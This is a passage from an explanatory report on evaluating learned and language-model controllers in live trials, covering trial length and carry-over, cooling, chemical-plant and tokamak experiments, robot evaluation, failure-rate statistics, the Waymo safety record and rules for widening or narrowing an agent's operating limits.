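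The other difficulty is carry-over, because each controller inherits the conditions that the last one left behind. In a system with a time constant $\tau$, the share of the old effect that remains after a time $t$ is $e^{-t/\tau}$. For a chamber like the Korean one, with a time constant of three hours:

| Time since the switch | Share of the old effect that remains |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 51% |
| 3 hours | 37% |
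| 6 hours | 14% |
| 9 hours | 5% |

Suppose energy use follows the chamber's temperature and the agent actually saves 8%. If the team switches controllers every 24 hours and keeps all the data, each day's average contains about an eighth of the previous controller's effect, so the measured saving falls to 6%. Leaving out the first nine hours after each switch almost removes the error but discards 37.5% of the data. Switching every three days would reduce that loss to 12.5%, but there would be fewer comparisons and the weather would be less similar between the periods compared.

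Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours of data after each handover. That was probably long enough for the chillers and pumps to settle, although a large building can hold heat for longer.

Discarded hours, like takeovers, can also hide the energy used to recover from the agent's choices. The team should report the energy used in those hours separately, or require both controllers to finish at the same temperature.

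### How many days the trial needs

The necessary length depends on how the expected saving compares with ordinary variation. Suppose that independent daily results vary by 10% (one standard deviation) and the team wants to detect a 5% saving. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real saving of that size. The number of days in each condition is

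$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 10^2}{5^2} \approx 63$$

where $\sigma$ is the daily variation and $\delta$ the saving. That makes 126 days altogether. A controller that records data every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, but they all share the same weather and deliveries, so they don't count as 288 results.

The pharmacy planned a two-week trial, with seven days under each controller. That may be long enough to show whether the agent handles a busy morning sensibly, but it is too short to show whether the agent is worth having, because the trial could reliably detect only a saving of about 15% or more.

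A longer trial carries more risk. At the planned rate of 200 commands a fortnight, the agent would issue about 900 commands in 63 days of control. The earlier estimate of 0.002 spoiled batches for the version with a separate sensor would rise to 0.009, just under the ceiling of 1 in 100 that the hospital might set. The pharmacy could shorten the trial by comparing days with similar weather and deliveries. If this cuts the unexplained variation from 10% to 5%, the pharmacy needs only 16 days in each condition.

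Luo and colleagues ran their trial for three months at each site, or about 45 days per controller. By the same formula, that would be long enough to detect a saving of roughly 6% if daily results varied by 10%.

### Cooling trials in buildings and data centres

Luo and colleagues reported savings of 9% at one site and 13% at the other, and the agent met the comfort constraints about as often as the old controller. The agent chose up to 12 settings every five minutes, and its operators gave it 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. A fixed rule chose how many chillers to run, because frequent starts are bad for them. The measured saving grew during the trial. The researchers suggest it grew because the agent had more data to learn from, because they fixed software faults, or because autumn left more room to save, but the trial's results don't show how much each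 of these contributed.

This is still one of the best-designed live trials of a learned controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts it only as two field experiments, because nobody has shown a broad and lasting rollout.

Google had earlier reported larger savings, based on weaker comparisons. In 2016 the company began to use a system that recommended settings to data-centre staff. DeepMind tested it in a live data centre, published a graph of a typical day with the recommendations switched on and then off, and claimed the system cut cooling energy by 40%. One typical day can't show how the saving changes with the seasons, and it leaves little time for carry-over to fade.

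Two years later, Google let the system carry out its own decisions because operators had found the recommendations too much work to implement. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports an improvement of 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and Google gave up some savings by keeping the agent within narrower limits than the equipment allowed. The improvement was measured against a historical baseline, and one operator said the agent had learned to exploit winter conditions, so part of the rise may have come from the weather rather than from learning.

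*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of the studies had put a learned controller in a real building. The paper also describes a trial by Silvestri and colleagues in a building that stores heat and cold in its own structure. Over a two-month cooling season, their agent controlled the indoor temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The trial did not cover a heating season, which would need its own trial.

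### Thirty-five days in a chemical plant

In early 2022, a learned agent ran a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. Yokogawa, which supplied the agent, and JSR, which owns the plant, reported that the ordinary controllers couldn't handle this part of the process, so experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand (Yokogawa, 2022).

The project took 18 months. The agent learned in a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design data. They tested the agent on past records, including how it would have responded to problems, and then on live data, checking whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. The existing interlocks stayed in place, and the staff had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned. The companies say that all the product met its specification and that people had to do little more than watch.

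They published no figures from normal control for comparison. The run shows that the agent could hold the column steady for five winter weeks, but it doesn't show whether the agent did better than the operators would have.

Yokogawa (2023) reports a longer run, in which the agent controlled the column for almost a year while the outside temperature ranged over about 40 °C. The company says the same model still worked after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Very few trials have covered so many conditions. The company also claims that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. That figure again compares one period with another, so a change in raw material or production rate could account for some of the difference. An occasional week of manual control during the year would have made the claim much stronger.

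### Fusion plasmas

Tokamaks suit this kind of trial because a discharge in these experiments lasts seconds at most, and each one starts with a fresh plasma. A laboratory can therefore repeat a test many times without waiting for a season to pass. However, a failed discharge can put heavy loads on the machine.

Degrave and colleagues ran their agents on a Swiss tokamak, where a single neural network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The network had trained only in simulation, and nobody adjusted it between training and the experiments. Besides the basic test, the agents produced several unusual plasma shapes and kept two separate plasmas stable for the full 200 milliseconds of the test. This was a demonstration of the agents' abilities, and the main results are errors against the targets and do not include a rate of failed discharges.

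*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) shows why one discharge proves little. An agent controlled how fast the plasma rotated in DIII-D, an American tokamak. It took over 1.5 seconds into the discharge, after the difficult start-up phase. The agent responded sensibly when the target changed, but the rotation stayed consistently off target. Later in the discharge, the rotation moved back towards the target without any action by the agent. Someone who looked only at the final error would have credited the agent with this improvement.

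*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with the controller that a Chinese fusion company normally uses. The agent took over in more than ten discharges and held the plasma steady while it was in control. In seven discharges that the researchers describe as representative, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about the same as the normal controller's, and the agent needed less effort from the control coil.

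The normal controller also achieves millimetre accuracy with some plasmas, but with others it leaves swings of about 5 cm. The agent's results look like those from the calmer plasmas, so it may not yet have been properly tested on the harder ones.

The rate of disruptions caused by loss of vertical control is a more important measure than any in millimetres. In an earlier series of 251 discharges on the same machine, 95 ended in a disruption, and loss of vertical control caused 77% of those, or about 29% of all discharges. To show reliably that an agent halves this rate, the laboratory would need roughly 125 discharges under each controller, about as many in total as in the earlier series.

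### Language-model agents

Few teams have published live trials of language-model agents on physical equipment, and Joo and Kim's 14 runs in Korea are unusually well documented. Du and colleagues describe agents at work on X-ray instruments and give advice on deployment, but they don't compare the agents with human operators. The facility could make a fair comparison simply by assigning similar samples at random to an agent or a scientist and counting the usable measurements per shift.

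A physical system keeps changing while the agent decides what to do, as a bench experiment with two small heaters in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* shows. GPT-3.5 took 34 seconds on average to reach a decision on the real heaters, and once took 73 seconds, compared with an average of 12 seconds on a simulated copy. The real heaters kept running while the model revised its plan, so the readings no longer matched the state it had planned for, and it had to revise again. The model's average error over time was about 35% larger than that of a conventional controller.

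GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these figures say little about current models, although any noticeable delay can cause the same problem.

The researchers also found the real runs hard to repeat because the starting temperatures and the conditions in the room kept changing. They did most of their comparisons in the simulator, which made the runs repeatable. But the simulator paused for each decision, which removed the delay that had caused much of the trouble. They could instead have kept the real heaters, tested the two controllers in random order, and started each run only when both heaters were within half a degree of a fixed starting temperature.

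### Comparing robots blind

A robot arm can attempt the same task many times a day, so carry-over and weather matter less. But somebody has to lay out the objects and decide whether the robot succeeded. That person may have helped build one of the policies and could easily favor it, for example by putting the cup a little closer to the gripper when that policy is next.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) addressed this with RoboArena, a network of evaluators at seven universities who use the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator chooses a task and a scene, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, and records which did better. Evaluators don't have to standardise scenes or objects across sites, because both policies in a comparison face the same ones. In the first study, they made more than 600 such comparisons among seven policies, and the researchers report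 that this method ranked the policies more accurately than conventional tests at a single laboratory.

A common way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time, even if A and C are never compared directly. This helps because each pair gets few comparisons. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so 600 comparisons give each pair about 29. With only those 29, one policy would have to win at least 21 for the difference to be statistically clear. The small real samples in *AnyRank* had the same problem.

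A ranking also doesn't show how well the best policy performs. A policy that drops a glass ranks above one that drops it and then knocks over the bottle. Anyone planning a live test needs to know the number of dropped glasses as well.

### Testing robots unattended

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built AutoEval, a system that removes most of the human work from robot trials. Researchers submit a policy to a queue. The robot attempts the task, a trained classifier determines from camera images whether it succeeded, and a separate policy puts the objects back for the next attempt. The system can run day and night, and its results agreed closely with those of tests done by hand.

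More attempts reduce chance variation, but they don't correct a classifier that makes mistakes. Suppose the classifier gets 5% of successes and 5% of failures wrong. A policy that really succeeds 95% of the time will then score

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 90.5\%$$

The policy's apparent failure rate is 9.5%, nearly twice the true rate, and even a million attempts would not correct the error. As the policy improves, the classifier's mistakes account for a larger share of the apparent failures. A person should therefore check a random sample of the recordings, including some that the classifier marked as successes.

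The team also needs to check the resets. If the reset policy leaves a drawer slightly further open each time, attempt 300 is easier than attempt 1. A gripper that breaks at midnight can cause hundreds of failures by morning. The team can limit both problems by running a simple, well-known policy every 20 attempts or so and pausing the queue when that policy's score changes.

Trials should run unattended only in a closed cell where the robot can't reach anyone. In a hospital corridor or a shop, the supervisor has to stay, and people won't return to their starting positions for the next attempt.

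## How much operation justifies wider limits

A trial that ends without an accident may justify widening the agent's limits, depending on how many exposures it included, how rarely the failures that worry the team occur, and whether the agent and its surroundings will stay the same.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with the same probability $p$ in each exposure, and the exposures are independent. It then gets through $n$ exposures without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

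$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a monitor takes over successfully in all $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$. A team therefore needs 300 successful takeovers without a failure before it can claim that its monitor fails at most 1% of the time.

California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company may test a light vehicle without one. If a car completes those miles without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is 3/50,000, or one crash in about 16,700 miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts the US rate for human drivers at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one in about 526,000. At that confidence level, the clean record rules out only cars that crash more than about 30 times as often as people. A car that crashed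 ten times as often as people would still have a 39% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without a crash. The safety driver may also have prevented some crashes by taking over.

A single crash in those miles would raise the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, or one in 10,500 miles.

The rule gives too low a bound if the exposures resemble each other. A car that circles the same quiet block all day accumulates miles quickly but encounters few new situations. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that even some doubt about whether the tests are independent eventually undermines the confidence a failure-free record can support.

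### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

Kalra and Paddock, who worked at RAND, applied the same calculation to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the number of miles without a death is

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.95)}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

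That is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies, that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, and that the human death rate is known exactly. It would also show only that the car is no worse than the average driver. If a car really is 20% safer, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion. Less serious events take far fewer miles to study. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the car matches the human rate of reported injuries.

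Strigini (2021) pointed out that the conclusion was not new. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, had argued that testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates required of critical software. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the aviation requirement behind that debate, which allows at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying continuously, so software far worse than the requirement could pass any test that a manufacturer can afford.

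According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities accept evidence of good development practice for software and don't ask for statistical proof. Britain's nuclear regulator wants both good engineering and independent checks, including statistical tests. It can ask for those tests because each protective system is one of several layers, so none has to be extremely reliable on its own.

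The nuclear approach suits an agent better, because nobody yet has a development process that guarantees how a neural network will behave. If a command filter, a runtime monitor and a safety instrumented system each fail 1% of the time, a team can test each one. The combined failure rate still depends on how often one cause disables several layers.

### Starting from earlier evidence

The calculations so far assume no knowledge of the agent from before the trial. Bayesian methods instead start with a prior, which describes what the team believes before the trial and how strongly, and update it with the results. But a full calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify so many numbers.

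Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only one or two statements that the team can defend, and assumes the worst about everything else. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give the example of a company that is 90% confident that its car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% belongs to a car just slightly worse than a human driver, since it is the hardest unsafe car to detect. After $n$ miles without a death, the company's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

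$$C = \frac{0.9\,e^{-\epsilon n}}{0.9\,e^{-\epsilon n} + 0.1\,e^{-pn}}$$

where $p$ is the human death rate per mile and $\epsilon$ is a hundredth of it. At 69 million miles, this comes to 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%.

That is a quarter of RAND's distance, but the driving has only raised the confidence from 90% to 95%. A company that starts with 10% confidence needs 476 million miles, more than in RAND's calculation. After one death, the method requires 3.88 billion miles to support a claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion in an ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start.

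The prior therefore needs its own evidence, such as tests of a simple safety monitor or the record of similar systems that went through similar checks. Strigini, who helped develop the method, acknowledged in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence one can have beforehand.

Bishop and colleagues apply the approach to the more modest question of how likely the next period of operation is to pass without an accident. The answer can help a team decide how quickly to expand a trial. Suppose the team is 90% confident that its agent practically never fails, and assumes nothing about the failure rate if that belief is wrong. After one failure-free stage, the same worst-case reasoning puts the risk of a failure in a second stage of equal length at no more than 2.6%. If the second stage is ten times as long, the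 risk could be as high as 7.3%.

Operation should be measured by exposure, such as distance driven, rather than by calendar time. If a company runs 10 cars safely for a year and then expands to 100, the larger fleet would drive the same distance in about five weeks, so the company would have to review the evidence much more often.

### Counting warning events

Accidents are rare, but hard braking, near misses and refused commands happen often enough to measure in a short trial. Safety researchers call these events leading indicators because they may help predict accidents. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking and system failures (Cannon, 2026, *California sets rules for driverless trucking*).

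Suppose a car brakes hard 50 times in 50,000 miles, and one in 1,000 hard stops ends in a crash. The estimated crash rate is then one per million miles, even though the car hasn't crashed. The car would need to drive three million miles without a crash to support that rate with the rule of three.

The saving depends entirely on the figure of one in 1,000, which may come from human drivers or an older version of the software. Engineers could halve the number of hard brakings by making the car brake more gently, but the number of crashes might stay the same or rise. An agent that fails to detect a hazard doesn't brake for it at all. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning, but they reject extrapolating it to support a safety claim.

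Refused commands in a plant are better evidence, because the team can measure part of the link between them and harm. The team counts dangerous requests in the live trial to get $p$ in the risk estimate. It measures $q$, how often the barriers miss such a request, by sending them dangerous commands on spare equipment. The test commands should resemble the agent's real ones, or the value for $q$ will be wrong.

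The log also has to show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that logs recording only whether software failed can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. For example, four errors in 50,000 decisions by a monitor could be four needless takeovers or four missed dangers. Re-simulation can help determine which they were.

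### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A sequential test, unlike a trial of fixed length, lets the team check its results after every command and stop early. This works because the team sets stopping boundaries before the trial that account for the repeated checks. Abraham Wald developed the best-known sequential test in the 1940s.

Suppose the pharmacy would accept an agent if 1% of its requests are dangerous, but not if 5% are. It counts each request, including those the filter refuses, and wants at most about a 5% chance of the wrong decision in either case. The test keeps a running score:

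- A dangerous request adds $\ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609$.
- Any other request subtracts $\ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.041$.
- The pharmacy accepts the agent if the score falls to $-2.944$ and rejects it if the score rises to $+2.944$. The boundary is $\ln(0.95/0.05)$.

In practice, the pharmacy can use a table:

| Dangerous requests so far | Accept the agent at command | Reject the agent if the latest dangerous request came no later than command |
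|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | Not possible |
| 1 | 112 | Not possible |
| 2 | 152 | 8 |
| 3 | 192 | 48 |
| 4 | 232 | 88 |

A conventional test with the same error rates needs 181 commands and accepts the agent if at most four are dangerous. The sequential test needs roughly 110 on average for an agent whose commands are dangerous 1% of the time, although some runs can need more than 181. The safety stopping rules still apply, so a dangerous command that gets past the filter ends the trial whatever the score.

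For very rare failures, a sequential test saves almost no testing. It would need 273 million miles without a death to distinguish a car as dangerous as a human driver from one 100 times safer, with the same 5% error rates.

### The driverless-car record

The largest body of live evidence comes from Waymo's robotaxis. In figures that Waymo (2026) released on 24 September, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

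| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The 95% reduction is based on about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Chance could have kept such a small count low, but even if the true average for that distance were nearly nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

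The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. These choices affect the result. For example, the benchmark for crashes causing any injury is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raises that benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

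The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, which makes it easier to beat. In a study led by the insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo's participation, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars of all ages, and 90% fewer than recent models. That suggests newer safety equipment explains only a little of the difference, though it doesn't show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers.

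Waymo did the main analysis itself, and its staff published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. Outsiders can repeat the calculations because Waymo publishes its mileage and links its crash counts to the reports it files with the federal regulator, but they have to trust the company's mileage figures.

Analysts point out that Waymo's cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). The comparison does not cover snow or freeways, and on freeways the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Crash counts also leave out other harm, such as a stopped car blocking an ambulance.

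Koopman and Widen warn that a lower total can hide a higher risk for one group. Waymo's breakdown shows no sign of this for the groups it covers. Injury crashes are 93% lower for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists. The breakdown does not separate children from adults.

Waymo's total mileage has probably passed RAND's figure of 275 million miles since June, but that alone doesn't show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. RAND's figure applies only if there were no deaths over those miles, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small to test for a difference. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 275 million miles.

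The figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on these streets. They are weaker evidence about the software running today, because they combine every release. If the latest release had driven 10 million of those miles and caused injuries at twice the rate of the others, the overall rate would rise by less than 4%.

### When the agent changes

Tests can support a claim about reliability only if they use the same version of the software, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). The statistics assume a constant failure rate, and an update can raise or lower that rate.

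A company can reuse some of its driving record after an update, and Zhao and colleagues calculated how much. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company wants 95% confidence that the new version is at least as safe as a human driver. If the company is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs no further miles. If it is 99% sure, it needs 19 million more miles without a death, and if it is 80% sure, it needs 170 million.

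The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed because the calculation for the old version included 90% confidence that it was 100 times safer than a human. The calculation for the new version includes no such confidence. It relies on a comparison with the old version, and that comparison has a one in five chance of being wrong.

Some changes support a stronger argument from past operation. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) considers a system to which engineers add an independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only prevent failures, the new system fails only in situations where the old one would also have failed. The old system's record then counts in the new system's favour, however safe the old system was. But even a perfect record for the old system can't make the team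 more confident in the new one than it is that the change did no harm. If the team is 90% sure the change did no harm, it has to test the new system to become more than 90% confident in it.

Retraining a neural network or replacing a language model doesn't meet this condition, because the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. The update can also change how well the barriers work. Bishop and colleagues note that engineers can't estimate a monitor's effectiveness without considering the particular vehicle it monitors, since different software causes different kinds of problems.

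Widening the limits is also a change, and a thousand safe commands between 4.5 and 5.5 °C provide no direct evidence about what happens at 6 °C. Even conditions that look easier need their own tests, given how inconsistent most of Li and colleagues' autopilots were.

| Change | Evidence that still counts | What the team has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| An extra independent monitor | Most of the operating record, if analysis shows that the monitor can only prevent failures | Tests of the monitor and a check for needless takeovers |
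| A new model version or rewritten instructions | Tests of the filter's fixed limits, the sensors and the stop control | Offline tests, the shadow run, supervisor drills and the count of dangerous requests |
| A new sensor or data feed | Tests of parts that don't use it | Tests of the filter and monitor if they use it, and a shadow run |
| Wider limits, a new season or a new site | The record within the old conditions | Hazard analysis and operation in the new conditions |

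The team can start retesting a new model by giving it the situations behind every earlier refusal, takeover and near miss. The team should withhold some of these cases from the engineers who prepare the update, because a model can learn to handle particular cases without improving elsewhere. The new version then goes through a shadow run while the old one stays in control. If the results are good, the new version gets control within the narrowest limits and starts a new sequential test. The old version should remain available in case the team needs to restore it.

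### A rule for moving up and moving back

Suppose the pharmacy has let its agent choose setpoints between 4.5 and 5.5 °C, and now wants to allow the full range of 4 to 6 °C. It could require all of the following:

1. The same version of the agent has run throughout, and the sequential test has accepted it.
2. No dangerous command has got past the filter, and reviewers can explain every refusal and takeover.
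3. The stage has included a delivery day, a hot afternoon and a full store.
4. The filter and the monitor, set to the new limits, have each passed 300 tests without a failure.
5. The estimated risk of the whole trial, including the next stage, stays below the hospital's ceiling of 1 in 100.
6. The next stage widens only one limit.

Say the agent has made two dangerous requests, both of which the filter refused, and the test accepts it at command 152. The test was designed to reject agents with a 5% rate, so the pharmacy plans with 5% instead of the 1.3% it observed. With the separate sensor, both barriers fail together about 0.02% of the time. The risk of the completed stage and of 200 more commands is then

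$$(152 + 200) \times 0.05 \times 0.0002 \approx 0.0035$$

This is below 0.01, so the pharmacy may move up if the other conditions hold. The 0.02% figure still assumes that only 1% of barrier failures have a shared cause, which separate tests of the two barriers can't confirm. The pharmacy should also test faults that could affect both, such as a power cut.

The 5% comes from commands within the old limits, so at first a pharmacist should approve each command below 4.5 or above 5.5 °C. The pharmacy runs a new sequential test on these commands, and the agent controls the wider range only after passing it. If none of the commands is dangerous, the agent passes after 72.

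For moving back, any one of these events is enough:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A dangerous command gets past the filter, or the air leaves the 3 to 7 °C band | End the trial and return to the fixed setpoint of 5 °C |
| The sequential test rejects the agent | Return to advisory mode until the team has found and corrected the cause |
| The supplier or an engineer changes the model or its instructions | Return to offline tests and shadow mode, then start again at the narrowest limits |
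| Conditions arise that the trial hasn't covered, such as a heatwave | Return to the old limits or the fixed setpoint until they pass |

Each time the agent passes a test, the pharmacy should start another, so that it notices if the agent gets worse. An agent with a 1% rate will fail about one test in 20 by chance. Each false alarm takes some staff time and loses the pharmacy a few days' savings on electricity.
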